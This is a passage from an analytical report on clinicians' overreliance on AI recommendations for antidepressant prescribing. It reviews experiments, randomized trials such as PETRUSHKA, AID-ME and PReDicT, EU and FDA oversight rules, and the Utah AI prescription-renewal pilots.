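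The experiment had 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The forcing designs made people do one of the following:

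- choose an answer first, then see the advice and revise
- wait 30 seconds for the advice
- click a button if they wanted the advice

The table shows how often people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

| Measure | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

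Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. It also didn't improve accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply how often people were right when the AI was right:

Ordinary designs: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72

Forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67

Forcing therefore seems to have raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right, presumably because they ignored more good advice. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. The loss is uncertain, since each average has a standard error of two or three points. Forcing could also be worthwhile with an AI that was wrong less often, if following bad advice did more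 harm than missing good advice, as it often would in prescribing.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the forcing designs, so the results don't show whether a hospital should make doctors wait or make them decide first. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less, so the design that best protects against the AI's errors might also be the one staff most want to switch off.

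The researchers also report that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking), but the evidence for this is thin. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in that group and from 50% to 37% in the other. The second drop was not statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two drops differ.

Forcing may work less well for clinicians than it did for these participants. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they rarely adopted it when it was right. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the order may not be the cause. But a design that makes prescribers commit to a drug before seeing the advice could lead them to pass over even more good recommendations.

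### Deciding first when time is short

A thirty-second delay matters little in a web experiment but adds up over a day of short appointments. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured this delay in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, with 316 online participants who played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien was a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

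Everyone had 20 minutes. About half the participants also saw timers, including one that allowed a minute per puzzle. In the table, overreliance is the share of inferior or wrong suggestions that people followed.

| Help and timing | Mean score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
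| Timer, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, it made little difference whether people saw the advice before or after making their own decision. With a timer, people who saw the advice first followed bad suggestions much more often, and deciding first cut this overreliance by 15 percentage points. Deciding first also took a third longer per puzzle and did not significantly improve the score. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while someone who decided first would finish about 22 puzzles and earn about 17 points.

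Total points are the wrong goal for a prescriber, because several good prescriptions don't make up for a dangerous one. Still, the calculation shows why a busy department might resist the change, since the time pressure that makes the safeguard useful also leaves clinicians less time to use it.

In a separate experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. If doctors do the same, giving them a little more time for difficult patients might not make them check the advice more carefully.

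### Fitting the help to the person

Slowing down only the people who need it would take less time than slowing down everyone. In the alien experiments, people who followed bad suggestions more than most in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. They might also benefit more from deciding first. On hard puzzles with a timer, deciding first raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%, although this analysis was exploratory.

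Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used the same puzzles to test whether software could identify these people and adapt to them (*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*). In their first study, with 147 participants, they had the AI give wrong advice on a few puzzles. Answers to two of these were enough to place 92% of people correctly in the more reliant or less reliant half of the group.

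The second study, with 526 people, used two such puzzles and then adjusted the help to how much each person relied on the AI. The more reliant people saw advice only when the AI was certain, while the others always saw it, usually before answering. The more reliant people scored 0.03 above the AI with this personalized help and 0.03 below it when they always saw the advice first. For the less reliant people, personalization did not improve the score, and it raised the average time per puzzle from 44 to 51 seconds. Overall, people scored 0.04 above the AI with either approach.

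Even the gain for the more reliant group depends on the generous assumption that the AI is uncertain exactly when its suggestion is wrong. This let the software withhold every wrong suggestion from these people. No antidepressant model can identify its own errors that accurately. The test puzzles would also be hard to use in a clinic. A hospital couldn't deliberately recommend the wrong drug for a real patient, so it would have to invent patients, and doctors might be more careful when they know it is a test.

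Software can also learn from data which kind of help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained such a system on the decisions of 142 people who prescribed exercise. For each decision, it could show a recommendation with an explanation, show the explanation alone, or let the person ask for advice, among other options. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who used a version trained to maximize accuracy made significantly better decisions than those given other kinds of help. A version trained to help people learn the task worked only for people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

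People with a low need for cognition also rarely asked for advice when they had to request it. If a clinic's system shows explanations only on demand, the doctors least inclined to question a recommendation might never open them.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) extends adaptive help to doctors making diagnoses, basing the help on how much the user trusts the AI at that point. Each participant worked through 30 problems, and the AI was right on 71% of the diagnoses. The researchers recorded the doctor's first answer to measure both overreliance and underreliance. Any clinical test of these remedies needs both measures, since a design can reduce overreliance just by making doctors ignore the AI.

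### Telling physicians whom the model learned from

A simpler remedy is to warn the physician, in one sentence, when a model's training data included no patients like the one being treated. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this warning with 32 physicians, who considered 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Half of the physicians were internal medicine residents, and the rest were blood and cancer specialists, most of them still in training.

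The physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue". They first saw results from a simulated randomized trial that favored red. Then they saw a simulated model's predictions for the patient, followed by information on whether the model had been trained on similar patients and how well it had performed on outside data. They chose a treatment after each step.

When the model predicted no survival benefit from red for a patient who met the trial's entry criteria, 21 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. When it also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 switched. They switched before learning anything about the model's quality, which Hussain and colleagues interpret as a tendency toward automation bias. It may also have been a reasonable response to the screen, which labeled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level".

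The warning lowered physicians' confidence in all four versions where it appeared, but it had less effect on their treatment choices. In one version, 23 physicians had switched treatments after seeing the model's predictions, and only three changed their choice after the warning. In another, nine changed their choice after the warning. The p value for that result was 0.008, above the stricter threshold of 0.0021 that the researchers set because they ran many tests.

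Physicians had little other evidence to rely on in these four versions, because the patient did not meet the trial's criteria either. The warning also came with the model's performance figures, which may have weakened it. One physician described it in an interview as "a disclaimer and not a big deal" because the model had performed well. Another test could show the warning without the figures and use cases with a known best treatment. The cases in this experiment had none, so we can't tell whether physicians were right to heed or ignore the warning.

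Six physicians also talked through one of these versions with a researcher. Only three of the 32 had changed their choice in that version, but the six interviewed tended to favor the trial's treatment after hearing the warning. Hussain and colleagues suggest that being observed may have affected them. The primary care interviews also warrant caution, because clinicians may be more skeptical of a model when explaining their reasoning to a researcher than when working alone.

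For three versions of the patient, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's findings in a matched group of patients outside the trial. Their confidence rose when it had and fell when it had not, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe this check afterward. A link to a validation page may therefore be a weak basis for a lasting decision to trust a tool. One of the primary care clinicians had asked for a trial showing that patients respond better to treatment when their doctors use the algorithm, which is easier to interpret than this kind of check.

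## Trials with real patients

In three randomized trials, doctors treated depressed patients with or without a prediction tool. This is close to the evidence the primary care clinician wanted. Patients did better with the tool in PETRUSHKA (2026) and AID-ME (2025), but PReDicT (2021) found no improvement in depression. Nobody planted wrong recommendations in these trials, so the results combine the benefit of a tool's good advice with the harm of its mistakes, and we can't tell from them how often doctors followed a mistake.

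### How PETRUSHKA chooses three drugs

For each of up to 16 antidepressants, the tool predicts the patient's symptoms after eight weeks, the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug, and the risk of each of 30 side effects (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025, *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*).

The symptom prediction has two parts. The researchers used English primary care records of 187,757 people taking fluoxetine to estimate how a given patient would do on that drug. They then used data from about 40,000 participants in 130 trials to estimate how the other drugs compare with it:

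predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

If a patient would probably score 12 on the Hamilton scale after eight weeks of fluoxetine, and similar patients score 1 point lower on escitalopram, the predicted score on escitalopram is 11.

The tool predicts the chance that a patient will stop a drug by multiplying odds instead of adding points. For example, if a patient has a 25% chance of stopping fluoxetine, the odds are 0.333. If another drug has an odds ratio of 0.8 compared with fluoxetine in the trials, the odds of stopping it are 0.333 × 0.8 = 0.267, or a 21% chance. The tool predicts side effects the same way, starting from the patient's risk on paroxetine.

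Symptoms, stopping treatment and side effects each make up a third of a drug's final score. The patient can name the side effects they most want to avoid, and the tool divides the side-effect third accordingly. Someone like Emma, from the slider experiment, could put most of that third on weight gain and sexual dysfunction. But she and her doctor could not give symptom remission more than a third of the total weight, which the sliders allowed them to do.

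With this method, much of the personalization comes from the patient's preferences. The fluoxetine prediction is the same number in every drug's total, so it can't change which drug ranks best on symptoms. The odds ratios are averages across trials, so the order of drugs for the chance of stopping is the same for every patient, as is the order for each side effect. A patient's own risks can still change the size of the gaps between drugs. But apart from the preferences, only the symptom differences between drugs can reverse the order of two drugs on a single outcome from one patient to the next.

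In the consultation, the clinician can first rule out drugs because of the patient's medical history or other medication. The patient then answers the questions about side effects, and the tool shows three options, each with its side-effect risks and up to five blue dots to show how strongly it is recommended. The drug's name appears only after someone selects an option. According to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, the process takes three minutes. That is about half as long as physicians spent with the sliders.

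Hiding the drug names keeps a doctor from passing over an option just because they never prescribe it. It also delays the doctor's own check until after the patient has chosen. A doctor who forgot to rule out venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease would have to catch the mistake when the name appeared.

### What changed for PETRUSHKA's patients

Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues (2026) randomized 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care, and included 493 in the main analysis (*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*).

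| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the prescribed drug by 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Stopped it because of adverse events | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) |
| Mean self-rated depression at 24 weeks (0 to 27) | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Mean self-rated anxiety at 24 weeks (0 to 21) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

For every ten patients treated with the tool, about one more was still taking the first drug at eight weeks than among ten treated without it. Roughly three fifths of that difference came from fewer patients stopping because of adverse events, as would be expected since the tool includes questions about which side effects patients mind.

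Patients can stay on a drug without getting better, which is a weakness of both this outcome and the stability scores built from health records. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched to another antidepressant by eight weeks. These patients presumably count as having stopped, although switching away from a drug that isn't working is sensible care.

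Prescriptions differed greatly between the trial's two groups, though its abstract does not report how often patients received the drug ranked first. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026), 29% of the PETRUSHKA group received mirtazapine, 28% escitalopram and 24% vortioxetine. In usual care, 52% received sertraline, 15% citalopram and 9% fluoxetine. At most 24% of the usual care group could therefore have received any of the tool group's three most common drugs, compared with 81% of the tool group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the tool changed the drug for at least 57 patients in every 100. In the 220-clinician experiment, by contrast, clinicians chose the first drug on a correct list in at most 38% of scored choices.

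It is a little surprising that a tool designed around side effects led so many people to mirtazapine, which is sedating and often causes weight gain. Perhaps these patients were more worried about nausea or sexual problems. Given the heavy concentration on three drugs, doctors might also get part of the benefit from a short printed list. The trial didn't test this, because it compared the tool only with usual care.

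### Self-ratings and blinded assessors

The improvement in symptoms is much less certain than the improvement in continuation. Depression and anxiety scores did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks, and the difference at 24 weeks appeared in the patients' own ratings. Psychiatric News Alert reports that psychiatric assessors who did not know each patient's group found no significant difference in symptoms at either point.

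The patients did know, and someone who has just helped a program choose their antidepressant may feel more hopeful about it and rate their mood more favorably. Also, only 258 patients, about half of those eligible, gave a depression rating at 24 weeks. Each group contributed 129 ratings, but different kinds of patients may have dropped out of each, which could bias the comparison. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data and the lack of double blinding limit the validity of the results. The assessors' finding also doesn't prove that the tool had no effect on symptoms, since a real but modest difference could fail to reach significance.

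Knowing their group could also have affected whether patients kept taking their drug. A patient who believes that a drug suits them may put up with two weeks of nausea that would make another patient quit. In an interview for HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledged that the trial can't separate the effect of better-matched drugs from the effect of involving patients in the choice. He is designing a double-blind study to do so. One way would be to ask every patient about side effects but use the answers to rank the drugs for only half.

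The trial contains almost no evidence about psychiatrists, although commentators have taken it to show that the tool helps family doctors more. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients (16%) stopped their drug with the tool and 66 of 234 (28%) without it. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients: 5 of 15 stopped with the tool and 3 of 18 without it. Gregory Simon, who wrote the editorial published with the trial, suggests two plausible reasons why the tool might help psychiatrists less: they already know more of the drugs, and patients who see specialists may be more motivated to continue.

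### AID-ME and its usage records

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested the ten-treatment model in psychiatric practices in Canada and the United States. They randomized 47 clinicians instead of patients so that no clinician would treat some patients with the tool and others without it. Clinicians in both groups received their patients' symptom questionnaire results and training on the Canadian guideline. Those in the active group also had the company's software, which combined the model's predictions with a set of rules that turned the guideline into advice for each visit.

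The researchers analyzed 61 patients. Twelve of the 42 in the active group (29%) were in remission when they left the study, after up to 12 weeks, compared with none of the 19 in the control group (p = 0.012). Patients in the active group also improved faster, by 1.26 points a week on a 60-point depression scale, compared with 0.37 in the control group. This evidence is better than PETRUSHKA's self-ratings in one respect, because neither the patients nor the people who scored their symptoms knew who was in which group.

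However, the trial was very small, and the result depends heavily on there being no remissions in the control group. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of such patients, or roughly two people, to remit in that group. If two had, the same statistical test would have given p = 0.19. The test also treats patients as independent, although several often shared a clinician, and this can make a result look more certain than it is.

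Recruitment was also uneven. Clinicians with the software enrolled 53 patients and those without it enrolled 21, although the two groups of clinicians were similar in size. The clinicians knew which group they were in, so those with the software may have chosen different patients or tried harder with them. The trial ended early when its funding ran out after delays caused by the pandemic.

Many of the trial's researchers, like the model's developers, had ties to Aifred Health. A registry entry for the trial, *Artificial Intelligence in Depression* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), names the company and lists industry among the funders. The researchers call for independent replication.

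The software recorded what clinicians opened at each visit, which few studies of such tools report.

| Visit | Logged in | Opened the treatment algorithm | Opened the AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 88% | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 71% | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 56% | 47% | 0% |

Clinicians looked at the predictions at about two thirds of first visits and almost never afterward. The researchers had designed the software to be used this way, since the model predicts only how an initial treatment will work. The single use at week 8 was a clinician's mistake. But clinicians kept opening the guideline algorithm, which gave new advice as the patient's symptoms changed and may have prompted them to raise doses or switch drugs sooner.

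The predictions could still have mattered, because a better first drug can help a patient for the whole 12 weeks. But the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the predictions rather than the algorithm. The records also don't show what clinicians did after opening the results. A clinician who prescribed escitalopram, which the model often ranked first, might have been following the ranking or might have already planned to prescribe it.

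### PReDicT and the limits of influence

The PReDicT test predicts, a week after a patient starts an SSRI, whether the drug will work, but it does not choose the drug. Patients look at pictures of faces and name the emotion each one shows, because antidepressants seem to make people read faces more positively well before their mood improves. The algorithm combines the change in their answers with early changes in their symptoms.

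*The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of 913 patients in five European countries, about three quarters of them from primary care. When the algorithm predicted that a patient would not respond, the clinician received advice to raise the dose, change the drug or add another. The researchers also ran the algorithm on patients in usual care but did not show the results to those patients' clinicians. The table shows how often clinicians changed the medication within two weeks.

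| Prediction | Clinician saw the result | Result hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Will not respond | 65% | 20% |
| Will respond | 15% | 16% |

The warning therefore increased treatment changes by about 45 percentage points, a far stronger effect than the antidepressant recommendations had on the 220 clinicians. The hidden results make it unusually clear that the test caused this increase.

Depression improved hardly more with the test than without it. By week 8, 55.9% of patients in the PReDicT group had responded, compared with 51.8% in usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Remission rates were also almost the same. Anxiety fell slightly more in the PReDicT group (p = 0.040), and patients in that group functioned better at 24 weeks (p = 0.004) but not at 48. These were two of many secondary outcomes, and the anxiety result was less robust in further analyses. *The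 cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment*, an economic analysis of the trial, found nearly identical gains in quality of life in the two groups (0.139 and 0.140).

The researchers give two convincing reasons for the disappointing result. The algorithm was right only 57.5% of the time, and clinicians who acted on a warning mostly raised the dose, which may not make common antidepressants more effective. Some of the researchers, including Browning, held shares in the company that owns the algorithm, so they had no obvious motive to play down its benefits.

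PReDicT also suggests how much overreliance can go unseen in a trial. If half the patients would have responded to their first drug, and the test was equally accurate for responders and non-responders, about 42 of every 100 warnings would have been false alarms. If clinicians also couldn't tell false alarms from correct warnings, about 19 of the 45 extra treatment changes would have been for patients who were going to get better without a change.

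### How the trials and the vignettes fit together

Recommendations gave no average benefit in the 220-clinician experiment but kept more patients on their drugs in PETRUSHKA. Both results can be right because the studies measured different outcomes. The experiment scored a prescription by its agreement with five experts, and the trial recorded whether the patient was still taking the drug. A patient might stay on a drug that the experts would have rated only fair, or tolerate a drug well while it slowly raises their blood pressure.

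The trial results are also averages, which can hide substantial harm. In PETRUSHKA, 17 in 100 patients stopped their drug with the tool and 27 in 100 without it. If the tool never led anyone to a worse drug, it helped ten in 100 patients to continue. But all 17 who stopped might have continued on the drug their doctor would otherwise have chosen, which would mean the tool helped 27 in 100 and harmed 17. The truth is probably much closer to the first possibility, but the trial result would be the same either way. Only an experiment that deliberately includes wrong advice, or a trial that identifies wrong advice afterward, can distinguish between these possibilities.

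Patients in the trials were also less likely to need a doctor to catch a dangerous recommendation. According to its UK registration, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), PETRUSHKA excludes people with an abnormal heart rhythm, a recent heart attack, poorly controlled epilepsy or urgent suicidal plans, and anyone who has already tried two antidepressants for the current episode. In the 220-clinician experiment, by contrast, every patient had a contraindication and one recommendation in three was wrong. Unlike the clinicians in that experiment, PETRUSHKA's clinicians could rule out unsuitable drugs before the tool ranked the rest.

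The difference in how much the advice changed prescribing is harder to explain, but the patient's role probably accounts for some of it. The clinicians in the vignette experiment had no patient in front of them and no particular reason to believe the list they were given. With PETRUSHKA, the patient had just said which side effects they feared and used that to pick one of three unnamed options. A doctor who then insisted on sertraline would be overruling the patient as well as the software. Involving the patient in this way may reduce underreliance, but it could make overreliance worse if doctors become reluctant to question a drug the patient has chosen, though no one has tested this.

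The prescribers also differed. Most participants in the vignette experiment were psychiatrists, while 460 of the 493 patients in PETRUSHKA's main analysis came from primary care, where doctors may have fewer firm preferences among the less common drugs. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because AID-ME reported a benefit in psychiatric practices. If that benefit is real, specialists can gain from a package that includes guideline reminders at every visit, even if a list of drugs alone wouldn't help them much.

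### What a trial would have to record

Measuring overreliance in a trial requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. This is rarely possible for predictions of which drug will work best, but it is much easier for safety, since a pharmacist can review the full medical record afterward and judge whether a recommended drug was unsuitable. For each patient, the trial would need to log:

- the drug the clinician had in mind before opening the tool
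- the full ranked list, the information behind it and the version of the model
- which screens the clinician opened, and when
- the final prescription and dose, with any reason for departing from the list
- the pharmacist's verdict on each recommended drug, made without knowing what the clinician prescribed

The software should also produce a list for patients in usual care but hide it from their clinicians, as the PReDicT researchers did with their predictions. Some doctors would prescribe venlafaxine to a patient with heart disease without any prompting, and the hidden lists would let researchers count how many. If clinicians prescribed an unsuitable recommended drug to 30% of such patients when they saw the list and to 10% when they didn't, the tool would account for about 20 of those 30 percentage points.

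PETRUSHKA's software already records how people use it, and the researchers recorded the final choice of drug separately. Because the software hides drug names at first, researchers could also measure how often clinicians back out of an option after learning which drug it is. If clinicians often backed out of unsuitable drugs but rarely out of suitable ones, that would be direct evidence that they were still checking the advice. Asking clinicians for their plan before they see the advice is harder, because it may change how they treat that advice. To test for this, researchers could ask a random fraction of clinicians and see whether the others prescribe differently.

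The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. If 5% of recommendations were unsuitable, a trial as large as PETRUSHKA would produce only about 14 unsuitable recommendations in the group using the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 30% versus 10%, researchers would need about 62 in each group, which means about 1,240 patients per group. A health system that used such a tool routinely could collect that many cases fairly quickly if, from the start, it had set up the logs and kept some of the lists hidden.

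## Whether a clinician's review is an adequate safeguard

In the trials with patients, the prescribing clinician was the last check on a wrong recommendation. Rules for medical AI in the European Union and the United States rely on the same check. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A model will sometimes recommend the wrong treatment.
2. The clinician can recognize when it does.
3. Having recognized the mistake, the clinician will prescribe something else.
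4. Patients are therefore protected from the model's mistakes.

### Testing the steps

A clinician's review catches some mistakes better than others. Doctors in a simulated ward stopped 83% of extreme overdoses and underdoses. But 220 clinicians rated wrong antidepressants only 0.12 points less helpful than right ones, even though the screen showed the fact that counted against the drug. And when prescribing, a clinician has no way to check whether a safe drug has been ranked above another that would have worked better.

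A reviewer also adds little if they miss the same cases as the model. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomized trial in which software analyzed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The dispatchers missed the patients the software missed, and others as well. Dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. They seem to have neglected the alerts, perhaps because the software did not explain them and raised many false alarms.

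Clinicians do not always take the third step, acting on a doubt. Nurses and physicians in the pilot experiment often accepted wrong recommendations despite trusting them less. Two junior doctors in the simulated ward accepted a dose they had just said they would stop, because a nurse pressed them.

Losses at the second and third steps compound. If clinicians recognized 80% of wrong recommendations and acted on 80% of those, they would stop only 64% of the wrong recommendations. Stopping one doesn't guarantee a good prescription either, because the clinician's own choice may be poor. By a rough estimate, half of the choices clinicians made unaided in the antidepressant experiment were poor.

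### Rejecting advice and judging it

A clinician who ignores nearly all advice will reject most of the wrong advice too. To test whether clinicians can tell right from wrong advice, we also need to know how often they reject correct advice.

| Participants | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care doctors in the simulated ward | 83% | 29% | 54 points |
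| Nurses and physicians judging written cases | 50% | 17% | 33 points |
| Physicians using a language model | 65% | 36% | 29 points |
| Dermatologists judging skin lesions | 86% | 90% | −4 points |

The last two rows count only cases in which the advice contradicted a right first answer or could have corrected a wrong one. The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the groups, but it shows that the first column can be misleading. The dermatologists rejected correct advice slightly more often than wrong advice, apparently because they stuck to their own answers whatever the AI suggested, yet that column makes them look like the safest reviewers.

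The value of a clinician's review depends on both how many wrong recommendations it stops and how many correct ones it rejects. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and doctors respond as they did in the simulated ward. They would stop about 41 of the wrong ones but also reject about 275 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one rejection in eight would be of a wrong recommendation. A doctor who rejected 90% of all recommendations, right or wrong, would stop 45 of the wrong ones, slightly more, but would get almost no benefit from the tool.

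### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Software that recommends treatments is generally high-risk because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, defined in the article as a tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

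As passed, the Act would apply these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Naming the problem in a law is sensible, but there is little evidence that awareness solves it. In the trial in Pakistan, altered advice misled some physicians even though they had all taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, though the course may have prevented other errors. A company could also give doctors every ability Article 14 lists without finding out how often they override the system when it recommends the wrong drug.

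### The US test for decision support software

In the United States, the possibility of review helps to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates at all. A 2016 law exempts decision support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. The agency explained its interpretation on 29 January 2026 in new guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In simplified form, the criteria are:

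1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and single test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

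A program that ranks antidepressants from a patient's record and questionnaire answers could plausibly meet the first three criteria, because the FDA accepts a prioritized list of treatment options. Whether it counts as a device would then depend on the fourth.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and on what data. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any missing or unexpected inputs.

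FDA also discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, and concludes that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool for dosing vasopressors in septic shock would presumably fail the criterion. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that FDA has not made clear when a decision counts as time-critical. Choosing an antidepressant is rarely urgent, but the primary care clinicians who tried the prototype said they had no time during an appointment to decide whether to trust each prediction.

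The findings on explanations suggest that software could pass this test even if clinicians don't catch its mistakes. In the antidepressant experiment, feature-based explanations showed relevant patient facts, which is part of what FDA asks for, but did not prevent the harm from wrong recommendations. Describing how developers tested a model may not help much either. In Kim and colleagues' study, such details did not detectably change physicians' confidence, and in Hussain and colleagues' study, most physicians misunderstood a validation check.

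Doctors can most realistically review a recommendation independently when they can read its basis. One of FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines and shows how the patient matches the criteria, so a doctor can compare the patient with the guideline. A neural network's ranking comes from thousands of earlier patients' outcomes, and no doctor can retrace it in an appointment, but FDA applies the same independent-review criterion to both kinds of software.

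The notice of missing inputs seems the most useful item on FDA's list. A doctor who reads that the ranking did not account for blood pressure knows to check it before prescribing venlafaxine. In the closest test so far, by Hussain and colleagues, a warning about training data changed few choices, so the notice still needs to be tested with wrong recommendations.

FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion. A developer could include wrong recommendations in that testing and count how many of them clinicians catch. But the law's criterion depends on what the software is *intended* to enable, so FDA may not be able to require a particular success rate.

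### AI that renews prescriptions

Two pilot programs in Utah plan to take the clinician out of most decisions. Both only renew existing prescriptions, a simpler task than choosing a drug. The health technology company Doctronic started its pilot in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer a few questions and pay $4.

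The second program is more relevant to antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* describes how Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, will use AI to renew common anxiety and depression drugs for stable patients. The table adds details from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* and, for Doctronic, from the law firm Dinsmore's summary, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

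| Safeguard | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may not do | Start a drug, change treatment or renew controlled substances | The same |
| Clinician reviews before the pharmacy gets the order | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement needed to continue |
| Clinician reviews afterward | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000, with 99% agreement needed |
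| Later checks | Random sample of about 10% | Monthly random sample |
| AI hands the case to a clinician | When its rules require it | For suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, among other reasons |

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to call for a halt to Doctronic's program, saying it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the program by replying that a physician was approving every renewal. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department concluded the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This defense covers only the program's first phase. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing all orders but that the company expected to move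 to fully automated refills soon.

The early results also depend on how well the physicians review the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, while *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives 97%. The higher figure is based on a lenient standard, under which a renewal is correct if at least one of two physicians agreed with it. If 91% is the average across individual reviews, only one of the two physicians agreed with about 12% of the recommended renewals, and both disagreed with 3%.

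Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions. If they knew its decision before making their own, they may have accepted some renewals they would otherwise have refused. A better check would have a physician decide from the patient's record without seeing the AI's decision. The state has since started an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

The physicians caught some problems. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 renewals. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If all 13 renewals were among the completed requests, they made up more than 2% of those requests.

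The review phases are too short to reveal rare harms. Legion Health can pass the first phase with up to four disagreements in 250 requests, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 4%. A dangerous mistake that happens once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 and a 29% chance of not appearing in the first 1,250.

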